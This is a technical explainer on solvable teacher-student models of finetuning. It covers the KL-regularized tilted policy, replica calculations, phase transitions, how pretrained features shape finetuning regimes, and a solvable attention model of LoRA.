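# Solvable teacher-student models of finetuning: when alignment training generalizes and when it collapses

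## What is a solvable model of finetuning?

Finetuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from other data. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Most knowledge about finetuning comes from experiments in which developers train a model, measure it, change a setting and train again. A solvable model of finetuning is a greatly simplified version of this process, whose outcome can be calculated from a few equations without running the training. A typical one has one or two layers of weights, random numbers for inputs, and a fixed rule that defines the correct answer to every input.

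Three outcomes of finetuning matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The first is generalization, which is whether the model also gives right answers on inputs absent from its training data. The second is mode collapse, where the model puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs although others are as good or nearly as good. The third is reward overfitting, which can occur when training optimizes an imperfect measure of what people want. The measured score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while what people want (the true reward) stalls or falls. In a solvable model, each outcome is a number, and researchers can calculate how it depends on the amount of data or the strength of optimization, and whether it changes gradually or abruptly.

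Most solvable models describe learning from correct labels or from a numerical reward. They don't include human preferences or safety behaviour, and their equations are the same whether the reward stands for a rater's approval or for points in a video game. They are relevant to alignment because they model the training procedure, which alignment work shares with other uses of finetuning.

### The stages of training

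A language model is first pretrained to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then trains it on a much smaller set of prompts with given answers, which raises the probability of those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) finetuning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, mainly divides methods by whether the model learns from outside examples or from its own output.

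The score can come from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard method. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ by 2, raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The reward model is trained to give the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality.

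When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can train a model without raters. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) contrasts this method, RL with verifiable rewards, with RL from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on a learned reward model.

RLHF usually includes a brake. The model as it stood before RL finetuning serves as the reference policy ("policy" is the RL word for a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs), and training maximizes

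average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for the answer and the reference model's. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift from the reference is penalized, so a small β means strong optimization of reward. Zhao gives a statistical reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model was trained on data near the reference policy, and the accuracy of its scores far from that policy is unknown. Some runs omit the penalty. For example, *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) writes the objective for verifiable rewards as expected reward alone.

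Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does either kind of finetuning with fewer computing resources. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, so LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### The tilted policy

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes a few lines. Fix one prompt. Write π_ref(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference policy and r(y) for its reward, and define a new policy by

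π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Now let q be any policy at all. Average both sides over answers from q, then subtract β KL(q ‖ π_ref):

E_q[r] − β KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π_β).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z does not depend on q. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when q = π_β, so the tilted policy π_β is the unique optimum.

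Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in essentially this way, using only the non-negativity of KL, while Zhao uses a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman also traces the formula back to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. When β is large, the tilted policy stays close to the reference. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers, which is why both mode collapse and reward overfitting can be traced to this formula. An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at any β.

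*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula covers both human-preference rewards and verifiable rewards, because only the origin of r(y) differs. It also cautions that practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, the two common ones for language models, optimize substitutes that only approximate the objective. Training would end at the tilted policy if it succeeded completely. Working out how much a network learns from a limited number of examples requires a different kind of model.

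### One teacher, one student

The standard tool for that problem is the teacher-student method. A teacher, a fixed function with known weights, labels a set of inputs, and a student network trains on those labels. Because the theorist chose the teacher, the theorist can calculate the student's error over all possible inputs instead of estimating it on a test set. Gardner and Derrida introduced the method in 1989 for the perceptron, the simplest neural network. In 1995 Saad and Solla, building on work by Biehl and Schwarze, published equations that describe how a two-layer student changes during training.

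A perceptron multiplies each entry of its input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Suppose the teacher and student are both perceptrons with 1,000 weights, and the entries of each input are independent draws from a normal distribution. How often do their outputs differ?

The two weight vectors, seen as arrows in a space of 1,000 dimensions, span a plane. Any part of the input perpendicular to that plane adds zero to both sums, so 998 of the 1,000 directions have no influence on either answer. Inside the plane the input is equally likely to point in any direction. The teacher's answer flips across a line at right angles to its arrow, and the student's answer flips across a line at right angles to the student's arrow. If θ is the angle between the arrows, it is also the angle between the lines, and the two perceptrons disagree exactly when the input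 falls into one of the two wedges between the lines. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so

error = θ/π = arccos(overlap)/π,

where the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents this geometric argument.

A student with overlap 0 is wrong half the time, the same as guessing. An overlap of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and an error of 33%. The error is still about 14% at an overlap of 0.9 and 4.5% at 0.99. It falls steeply as the overlap approaches 1, reaching 1% at 0.9995. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) replaces the single sum with a vector of several components and derives a longer formula for the error, which reduces to arccos(overlap)/π when there is only one component.

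### Why a few numbers can replace thousands of weights

There is a second route to the same formula, and it carries over to larger networks. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, start from the two weighted sums, the student's and the teacher's. For random normal inputs these sums jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and two variances and a covariance fix such a distribution completely. For D weights they are

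Q = (student · student)/D, R = (student · teacher)/D, S = (teacher · teacher)/D.

The teacher never changes, so S is a constant, and setting it to 1 leaves Q and R. The overlap is then R/√Q. Two students with different weights but the same Q and R make equally many mistakes. Physicists call such numbers order parameters, meaning the few quantities that are enough to describe a very large system. A two-layer network has more of them, with one R for each pair of a student unit and a teacher unit, and one Q for each pair of student units, including each unit paired with itself. With four hidden units in each network, there are 26 order parameters, regardless of the input's size.

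The student trains on random examples, so a second draw of examples would give it different weights. The order parameters still become predictable in the high-dimensional limit, where the number of examples N and the number of dimensions D grow together at a fixed ratio α = N/D. The ratio is fixed because a student with D unknown weights generally needs a number of examples proportional to D. In a model with two training stages, each stage has its own ratio. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, write these as α_PT for pretraining and α_FT for finetuning.

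In this limit the fluctuations typically shrink like 1/√D. The overlap between a student with random weights and the teacher has a magnitude of roughly 0.03 at 1,000 dimensions and 0.001 at a million. The same averaging works during training, so two students with different training sets end up with practically the same order parameters even though their weights differ. These results depend on the inputs being random. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the wider field, still lists moving beyond Gaussian data as an open direction.

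### Equations for one-pass training

If the student sees each example only once, its current weights are independent of the next example, so averaging over that example requires knowing only Q and R about the weights. The training rule adds a small correction to the weights after each example. The inner product of this correction with the teacher's weights gives the change in R, and expanding the squared length of the new weight vector gives the change in Q. Each example changes R and Q by an amount of order 1/D, so over D examples the changes add up to order 1 while the randomness averages out. The result is a pair of ordinary differential equations for R and Q, with α as the time.

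The equations are useful only if they close, meaning that the rates of change depend only on the order parameters. They do for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that equations of the Saad–Solla type are exact in the limit of large input dimension D. The expected distance between the true and predicted order parameters is at most a constant divided by √D. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a smooth, bounded activation function. In their experiments, a single training run with 784 input dimensions already lay very close to the predicted curve.

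In the same study, the error hardly changes for a long stretch of training because every student unit has about the same overlap with every teacher unit. Then each student unit specializes on one teacher unit, and the error drops steeply. The equations show why the error stalls and then drops, which a plot of the error alone would not.

### The replica method

Real finetuning often goes over the same examples several times. The weights then depend on the whole dataset, so the averaging step used for one-pass training no longer works. Physicists handle this case by studying the end of training rather than its whole course, using a technique they developed for disordered magnets.

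The central quantity is once more a normalizing sum, Z, this time over all possible students, each with a weight that says how well it fits the data. If the student's weights can only be +1 or −1 and the labels contain no noise, one can take Z to be the number of students that reproduce every label. The order parameters of a typical student follow from the average of log Z over random datasets. The logarithm is essential. Z varies exponentially from one dataset to the next, so a few freak datasets would dominate a plain average of Z. Unfortunately the average of a logarithm is hard to compute. The replica method gets around this with the identity

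⟨log Z⟩ = limit, as n → 0, of (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n,

where the angle brackets denote the average over datasets. For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies (replicas) of the student that share one dataset, and its average is often within reach. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, breaks the calculation into four steps:

1. Write out the n copies and average over the data. This ties the copies to one another.
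2. Express the result through order parameters, usually overlaps between pairs of copies.
3. Let the dimension go to infinity, so that one set of overlaps dominates the whole expression.
4. Guess the pattern of these overlaps, then continue the formula from whole numbers n down to n = 0.

The usual first guess is replica symmetry: every pair of copies has the same overlap.

This calculation is not a proof. A formula for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on does not automatically determine what happens as n approaches zero. The calculation also swaps the order of two limits without justification, and the guess in the last step may be wrong. One can test whether the solution is stable and compare it with simulations, but the method itself provides no stronger check.

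The replica method has a very good record, though, and mathematicians have since confirmed many of its results by other means. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved replica formulas for perceptron-like models, some of them decades old. They assumed random data and a student that knows which distribution the teacher's weights came from and makes the best possible use of the examples. Reeves and Pfister (2019), in *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE*, describe their own proof for the linear model. Students that minimize a loss function are closer to practice. For these, Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved the replica-symmetric formula even for non-convex losses, which may have several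 separate minima, provided that a stability condition holds. Where the condition fails, the formula is known to be wrong. So a replica result for a single layer with Gaussian data deserves a lot of trust once stability has been checked, while results for deeper networks have less support.

### Three grades of "solved"

Researchers use "solved" for both proved results and replica results, which are less certain. A proved formula holds exactly under its stated assumptions, either at any size, as with the tilted policy, or in the high-dimensional limit, as with the equations of Goldt and colleagues. A replica result is probably exact in that limit, but nobody has proved it for the model in question.

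The weakest grade is approximate closure. The equation for one order parameter contains a quantity outside the set of order parameters, the equation for that quantity contains another, and so on indefinitely. The theorist truncates the chain with an assumption, such as treating a distribution as Gaussian when it is only approximately Gaussian. The resulting error may not shrink as the network grows, and its size can be found only by simulation.

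A single paper can contain both proved and unproved results. Anguita and colleagues prove a theorem about which solution finetuning selects in their network, then use the replica method to find how far that solution lies from the teacher. Patel and colleagues derive their learning equations with a heuristic argument from physics, which they expect the techniques of Goldt and colleagues would make rigorous. Like the replica results, these equations are very likely exact but have not been proved.

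### What makes a transition sharp

Some of these solutions contain phase transitions, which Reeves and Pfister describe as points where an arbitrarily small change in a parameter causes a large change in the quality of the estimate. More precisely, a sharp transition is a jump or a kink in the high-dimensional limit.

The best-studied example is the perceptron whose weights are all +1 or −1. As α grows, the error of the best possible student falls steadily until α ≈ 1.249, where it drops to zero. It drops because exponentially many students fit all the labels below this threshold, but only the teacher does above it. (A label carries at most one bit, so no method could identify the teacher below α = 1.) Barbier and colleagues, who confirmed the threshold, also computed the error for teachers whose weights are a mixture of zeros and normally distributed values, and found that it falls smoothly,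 with no transition. The network and the labelling rule are the same in both cases, so a sharp transition in a solvable model may depend on a single assumption about the teacher.

Training also may not find the teacher even when there is enough data for perfect generalization. The best efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues know of for the ±1 perceptron reaches zero error only above α ≈ 1.493. They tend to think that no efficient algorithm can find the teacher between this threshold and the lower one, where the examples first determine it.

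A kink is a milder change. For example, if the student sees only the size of the teacher's weighted sum and not its sign, the same algorithm does no better than guessing until it has one example for every two weights, and then it starts to improve.

No finite network can have a true jump or kink. In a finite model, Z is a finite sum of terms that vary smoothly with settings such as the noise level, so its logarithm is smooth too. Chance also smooths the curve of error against the amount of data. With 100 weights, one set of 115 examples may be enough to identify the teacher while another set of 135 is not, so the average error over many datasets falls gradually across the whole range. This range narrows as the model grows, and shrinks to a point only in the limit of infinite size.

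A steep drop in a measured curve may be a sharp transition smoothed by the model's finite size, or it may be a crossover, which is fast but stays smooth even in an infinitely large model. The drop that Goldt and colleagues observed when the student's units specialize is a crossover, since their equations have smooth solutions. Telling the two apart requires repeating the measurement at several model sizes, with the amount of data scaled to match, and checking whether the drop keeps getting steeper as the models grow.

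## When do pretrained features help a finetuned model generalize?

A finetuning dataset is usually too small to determine a network's weights, so many different students fit it equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, which come from pretraining. Pretrained features help when they lead training to students that also do well on new inputs. Anguita and colleagues calculated this effect in a network simple enough to follow each feature separately. Their model covers supervised finetuning with correct labels and does not include human preferences.

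### A network with one path per feature

In a diagonal linear network, each input x_d passes through its own hidden weight w_d and readout weight v_d, and the output is the sum of v_d · w_d · x_d. The network therefore computes only a weighted sum, with effective weights β_d = v_d · w_d. It still learns differently from a one-layer model. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so a pair of small weights grows slowly at first and then ever faster. If all weights start small, the few most useful ones fit the data before the rest have moved much, and the result is sparse, meaning that few effective weights are far from zero. If the weights start large, training spreads small changes over all of them. (The full model also has a second copy of every path, which it subtracts, so that the output can start at zero.)

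The pretraining teacher uses only a fraction of the features, with weights of equal size and random sign. The finetuning teacher also uses few features, some shared with the pretraining teacher and some new. In the basic case, pretraining has at least one noise-free example per dimension (α_PT ≥ 1), which is enough to recover the pretraining teacher exactly. Before finetuning, every readout weight is reset to a fixed value γ. The hidden weights are kept, but those of the two copies are added together, which returns the output to zero.

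Anguita and colleagues proved that finetuning then ends at the solution with the smallest total penalty among all those that fit the data. A feature with effective weight β contributes

q(β) = (K/4) · [1 − √(1 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z)], with z = 2β/K.

K reflects how large the feature's weights are when finetuning starts:

K = 2c(1 + λ) · (1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²)) + γ².

Here β_PT is the feature's effective weight after pretraining, c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, and λ is how that size is split between the layers, from −1 (all in the readout) to 1 (all in the hidden layer).

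The formula has three simple limits. If K is close to zero for every feature, the penalty is proportional to the sum of |β|, the L1 norm, which favours sparse solutions. If K is very large and the same for every feature, the penalty is proportional to the sum of β², the squared L2 norm, which favours many small weights. If K is proportional to |β_PT| and large compared with β, the penalty is the sum of β²/|β_PT|, so the same β is penalised less on features with larger pretrained weights.

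This weighted L2 penalty is easiest to see in linear probing, which freezes the hidden weights and trains only the readout. After pretraining from small weights of equal size in both layers, a feature's hidden weight is √|β_PT|. For the feature to have an effective weight of β, its readout weight must be β/√|β_PT|. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared readout weights, and that sum is the weighted penalty. Lippl and Lindsey (2023) point this out in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, the forerunner of this theory.

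Suppose finetuning needs an effective weight of 1. A feature pretrained at 1 has a hidden weight of 1, so it needs a readout weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1. A feature pretrained at 0.01 has a hidden weight of 0.1, so it needs a readout weight of 10, which gives a penalty of 100. When the hidden weights train too, they can grow, so the readout weight doesn't have to be as large. Under the full formula, the ratio of the two penalties is then about 9 if the layers started out equal, and about 15 if λ = 1. It returns to 100 only when finetuning needs an effective weight much smaller than 0.01. A weak pretrained feature is therefore much less of an obstacle to full finetuning than to linear probing.

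### Four regimes and a trade-off

Two numbers describe the penalty on a feature. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the finetuned weight grows by 1%. It is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2, so a low value favors sparsity. The pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained weight grows by 1%. It is 0 if pretraining has no influence and −1 for the weighted L2 penalty.

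Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes. "Rich" means that finetuning keeps learning features, and "lazy" means that it mostly reuses them unchanged.

- Regime I is rich and independent of pretraining (L1).
- Regime II is lazy and dependent on pretraining (weighted L2).
- Regime III is lazy and independent of pretraining (plain L2), so pretraining was wasted.
- Regime IV lies between these limits and combines some preference for sparsity with some reuse.

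The best combination would be an ℓ-order of 1 with a dependence of −1, but no initialization achieves it. When c and γ are close to zero, K is proportional to |β_PT|, so doubling both the pretrained and the finetuned weight doubles the penalty. The ℓ-order and the dependence must then add up to 1, so any gain in sparsity reduces reuse by an equal amount. Larger values of c or γ weaken the influence of pretraining and raise the sum to at most 2.

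Raising c or γ moves the network towards regime III. Lowering λ moves it gradually from regime II through IV to I. No threshold separates the regimes. For example, when the finetuned weight equals the pretrained one and c and γ are near zero, the formula gives an ℓ-order of 1.96 at λ = 1, 1.43 at λ = −0.9 and 1.23 at λ = −0.99.

Anguita and colleagues attribute the effect of λ to the relative size of the layers' weights. If the readout dominates, the hidden weights stay comparatively small during pretraining, so resetting the readout removes most of what the network learned. This explanation holds when the initial weights are about as large as the learned ones. But if the initial weights are tiny, the same equations imply that both layers grow to nearly equal size whatever λ is. The pretrained features then fade when λ is near −1 because the hidden weights of the two copies have opposite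 signs and cancel when added.

### Which regime suits which task

We can measure the trade-off by the number of examples needed to recover the finetuning teacher. *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization* (Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka, 2009) uses the replica method to find this number for noise-free data. Plain L2 needs one example per dimension, however sparse the teacher is. L1 needs 0.83 if half the features are active and, by the paper's formula, about 0.33 if a tenth are. For weighted L2, we can estimate the number by counting unknowns, since each example gives one equation. If pretraining used 10% of the features and the others have pretrained weights of practically zero, the student needs about 0.1 examples per dimension, as long as it needs no new features.

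The table applies these results to a pretraining teacher that used 10% of the features. Each entry is the number of finetuning examples per dimension (α_FT) required for exact recovery.

| Penalty | Finetuning uses the same features | Finetuning uses a tenth of them | Finetuning uses equally many new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (regime I) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Weighted L2 (regime II) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
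| Plain L2 (regime III) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the second task uses only a tenth of the pretrained features, even L1, which ignores pretraining, beats weighted L2. A student that searched only the pretrained features for a sparse solution would beat both, with about 0.03 examples per dimension. Regime IV approximates such a student. Anguita and colleagues found the same pattern in error curves that they calculated with the replica method and checked by training diagonal networks. Regime II does best when the tasks share all their features, regime IV when the second task uses a subset, and a network close to regime I when the features are all new.

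The L1 threshold is a sharp but continuous transition. The error has a kink there and rises continuously from zero just below the threshold, according to *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013). An actual diagonal network has a smooth crossover instead, because its initial weights are never exactly zero. This makes its penalty smooth at zero, where |β| has a corner. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a sparse teacher almost never satisfies the condition for minimizing a smooth penalty. The student's error therefore falls steeply near the L1 threshold but reaches zero only at α_FT = 1.

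All this assumes that pretraining recovered its teacher. With few pretraining examples, λ hardly matters because the network has learned too little to reuse. With more examples, but still fewer than one per dimension, a negative λ can help even if the two tasks share every feature, because it lets finetuning correct what pretraining got wrong. After perfect pretraining, a negative λ increases the error on such tasks.

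### Tests in image classifiers and a small Transformer

To test these ideas in a deep network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 98 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and finetuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this for fifty random splits. To imitate λ, they multiplied the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network by a factor κ. Networks with κ below the standard value of 1 generalized better after finetuning. As the theory predicts, larger initial weights overall made finetuning worse, and a smaller readout helped at intermediate sample sizes.

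The values of κ did not rank in a consistent order, though, and the differences between neighbouring values were not statistically significant, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its shape. The advantage of a small κ also appeared when the second task was reading house numbers, when the classes were split 60 to 40, and, slightly weaker, with a different optimizer. The experiments did not control how many features the image tasks shared or how sparse they were, so they cannot be used to test the predicted error curves. A ResNet also has no pair of copies whose hidden weights could cancel, so the link between κ and λ is an analogy.

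After finetuning, the last layer's activity occupied fewer dimensions than before, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining, as expected in regime IV. Lippl and Lindsey had seen the same pattern in a ResNet after shrinking all its weights between pretraining and finetuning, which also improved accuracy. In a Vision Transformer, however, the pattern appeared without any rescaling, and both shrinking and enlarging the weights reduced accuracy. They suggest that the standard initialization may already put this architecture in regime IV. If so, the right adjustment depends on the architecture, and a theory of shallow networks cannot determine it.

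The newer study's only Transformer experiment used a model with a single hidden layer and trained it on arithmetic instead of language. Anguita and colleagues pretrained the model on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194 (keeping only the remainder after division by these numbers). They then finetuned it on modular addition with nine moduli, although a figure caption calls this task multiplication. Over 25 runs per setting, smaller initial embedding weights generally gave lower errors. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the pretraining moduli were noticeably harder, as expected if the network reuses features tied to the pretraining moduli's prime factors.

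### How many pretrained components to keep

Researchers had earlier studied whether finetuning should change the features at all. In 2019 Lampinen and Ganguli analysed transfer in deep linear networks and found that it works better the more similar the two tasks' features are. In *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that full finetuning can do better than linear probing on inputs like the training data but worse on unfamiliar ones. They attribute the worse performance to feature distortion, in which finetuning changes the features only along directions that the training inputs cover, so the readout no longer fits the features of unfamiliar inputs.

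Linear probing avoids this distortion but requires choosing how many features the readout should use. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) solved a model of this choice in *Optimal Representation Size*. Pretraining in their model is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which unlabelled data vary most. The student keeps the top few directions and fits a linear readout on them to a separate labelled dataset. The data have variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is s.

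The first obstacle is that random data seem to have structure. With as many samples as dimensions, the measured variances of the components range from 0 to 4 although every true variance is 1. A spike separates from this spread only if

s > 1 + 1/√α_PT.

This is the BBP transition. It takes its name from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), who proved it for complex-valued Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* and conjectured the same threshold for real data, which later work confirmed. Below the threshold, the top component has zero overlap with the spike in the high-dimensional limit. Above it, the squared overlap is

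(1 − 1/(α_PT(s − 1)²)) / (1 + 1/(α_PT(s − 1))).

For s = 3 it is zero up to α_PT = 0.25, then rises to 0.5 at α_PT = 1 and 0.83 at α_PT = 4. The transition is sharp, with a kink at the threshold.

The second obstacle is the small number of labels. When there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions, the error often has two local minima, one with few components and one with nearly all. The error peaks between them, where the number of components equals the number of labelled examples. There the student has just enough components to fit every label, including the noise, and the error becomes infinite in the high-dimensional limit.

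Suppose that s = 3, the teacher depends only on the spike, there is half a labelled example per dimension, and the label noise variance is a tenth of the teacher's squared length. In units of that squared length, and excluding the unavoidable noise, the error with all components is 0.475. With only the top component, the error is 3 if the spike is undetectable, which is no better than always answering zero, but 0.19 at α_PT = 4. The two choices give equal error at α_PT ≈ 1.6. There the best number of components jumps from nearly all to very few, while the lowest achievable error has a kink but does not jump. The error formulas are proved, but the location of the jump is approximate because Njaradi and colleagues compare the two extreme choices, not the exact minima.

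With more labelled examples than dimensions, the change is milder. Keeping every component is best until labels become too scarce, and the best number to keep then falls continuously. In the example with α_PT = 4, the fall begins at 1.8 labelled examples per dimension, or at 9.3 if the noise variance equals the teacher's squared length. Noisy labels thus make it worthwhile to discard components even when labels are plentiful.

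Linear autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, followed these predictions closely. Nonlinear ones deviated when pretraining data were scarce. Njaradi and colleagues also probed checkpoints from successive stages of pretraining for Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. With 2,000 labelled examples of a sentiment task, models with longer pretraining gained more from discarding components. With much more data, keeping all or nearly all components worked best, as predicted. Keeping many was also best with only about 100 examples, which they attribute to a weak overlap between the task and the model's dominant directions. Corrupting the labels lowered the best number of components to keep, as in the theory. The Pythia experiments show the predicted direction of change but do not establish a jump.

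### When a strong feature increases the error

If the student keeps every component, it faces plain regression on features of very unequal strength. Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derived the error of a student that fits every label exactly with the smallest possible weights. Let c = 1/α_FT be the number of dimensions per example, and let the spike have variance 1 + g where other directions have variance 1. For a teacher of length 1 that lies along the spike, and labels without noise, their formula simplifies to

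error = (1 − 1/c) · c²(1 + g)/(c + g)².

With 100 dimensions per example, the error rises from 1.9 at g = 1 to 25 at g = 100, then falls to 0.97 at g = 10,000 and 0.01 at g = 1,000,000. A stronger spike lets the student estimate the weight along the spike more accurately, but any remaining mistake in that weight adds more to the error because inputs vary more in that direction.

Li and Sonthalia classify such cases by how the error behaves as c goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the error goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a finite value, and catastrophic if it becomes infinite. For this teacher, overfitting is tempered when g stays constant, catastrophic when g grows more slowly than c², tempered again when g grows at the same rate as c², and benign when g grows faster. They call these changes phase transitions, but the categories are defined only in the limit of infinite c.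 At any fixed c above 1, the error varies smoothly with g.

"Catastrophic" also overstates how bad the error is here. The correct answers have variance 1 + g, which is the error a student would get by always answering zero. At g = 100, this student's error of 25 is about a quarter of that. Relative to that baseline, a stronger spike always helps this student.

A feature can therefore be easy to detect and still raise the absolute error. For c > 1, a teacher along the spike gives a lower error than a teacher at right angles to it only if g > c(c − 2). At c = 4 that means g above 8, whereas the BBP threshold is g = 2. (Li and Sonthalia quote a higher threshold, (1 + √c)², at which the spike becomes as large as the strongest random direction.)

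The outcome is worse when the labels are not a plain weighted sum of the inputs. If they depend on the spike's contribution more or less strongly than on the rest, benign overfitting is impossible, and overlap with the spike helps only when the two strengths are not too different. Three-layer nonlinear networks behaved similarly in simulations, where greater overlap with the spike increased the error when the spike's contribution had a coefficient of 0.1, reduced it at 1 and increased it at 10. The theory also covers the case where the labels depend on the spike differently in use than in training. Overfitting is then catastrophic for any spike that grows with c, however fast, because the student applies the dependence it learned in training to inputs that vary enormously in the spike's direction.

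## How does pretraining limit or slow a LoRA adapter?

LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a low-rank correction to them, whereas the students in the previous section either retrained all their weights or fitted a new readout to frozen features. Errors from pretraining therefore remain in the network unless the low-rank correction can fix them. In one model from 2026, these errors limit how accurate the finetuned network can become, and in another from the same year, good pretraining makes finetuning slow. Both models describe supervised training on a teacher's labels, without human preferences.

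### Pretraining errors act as label noise

Attention is the operation in a Transformer that lets each token of a sequence draw on the others. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, solved a model with a single attention layer. A sequence has T tokens, each a vector of D random numbers, and the layer gives tokens a and b the score

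(x_a · S x_b + (w · x_a)(w · x_b)) / D.

The model subtracts the average score, then applies a softmax to turn each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token a is the weighted average of all tokens. Pretraining fits the D by D matrix S with the vector w held at zero. Finetuning freezes S and fits w, which is a rank-one LoRA correction.

The teacher has the same form, with a matrix S\* and a vector w\*. Pretraining labels depend only on S\*, while finetuning labels depend on both, and the scores have noise of strength Δ in both stages. Because S has about D²/2 independent entries, α_PT here means the number of pretraining sequences divided by D², while α_FT is still the number of finetuning sequences divided by D. A typical example in the paper uses α_PT = 0.1 and α_FT = 3, which for D = 1,000 means 100,000 pretraining sequences and 3,000 finetuning sequences.

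So few finetuning sequences cannot reveal what is wrong with S. The error is spread over D²/2 numbers, and a rank-one correction can change only one direction. In any single direction the error is negligible, but over all directions it adds up to a random amount in every score. In the high-dimensional limit, this amount is Gaussian and independent of the part of the score that depends on w\*. Finetuning therefore proceeds as if pretraining had been perfect and someone had added noise to the labels. The variance of this effective noise is

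Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀ − 2M + Q,

where Q₀ and Q are the squared sizes of S\* and S (the sums of their squared entries, divided by D²) and M is their inner product on the same scale. The last three terms are simply the squared distance between the two matrices.

The formula is exact if the layer divides the scores by T instead of applying a softmax. For this linear version, the average over new sequences gives

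test error = (1 + 1/T) · (Δ_eff + 1 + q² − 2m²),

with q = w · w/D and m = w · w\*/D. If w has the best length for its overlap o with w\*, the bracket becomes Δ_eff + 1 − o⁴. Pretraining errors thus do damage twice. They set a floor of Δ_eff that no amount of finetuning data can lower, and they make w\* harder to find. The fourth power also means that a mediocre correction achieves little. An overlap of 0.5 removes 6% of what a perfect correction would remove, and an overlap of 0.9 removes 66%.

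Duranthon and colleagues combined two earlier solutions, one for each stage of training. Both rely on the replica method and related techniques. Mathematicians have proved the resulting kind of formula for similar models but not for this one. The stability conditions held in every case Duranthon and colleagues plotted, and simulations closely matched the formulas.

### How much to regularize pretraining

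During pretraining, a penalty λ on the squared weights keeps S from fitting noise. In the linear version, the test error on the pretraining task is proportional to Δ_eff, so the λ that is best for pretraining is also best for finetuning and can be chosen without knowing the finetuning task. With a softmax, Δ_eff captures most of the effect of pretraining but not all of it. Still, in every case examined, a lower Δ_eff gave a lower finetuning error.

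The size of S matters as well as its direction. Suppose that Q₀ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, so that Δ_eff would be 2.25 without pretraining and 0.25 after perfect pretraining. If S has an overlap of 0.8 with S\* (treating both matrices as long vectors) but is 1.5 times too large, Δ_eff is 1.95, hardly better than no pretraining. Multiplying S by the single number M/Q, here 0.53, lowers it to 0.97. In general this rescaling leaves

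Δ_eff = Δ/2 + Q₀(1 − overlap²),

so a developer who rescales should choose the λ that gives the highest overlap, even if another λ gives a lower pretraining error. Rescaling also helped in simulations with a softmax, where the best factor was somewhat below M/Q.

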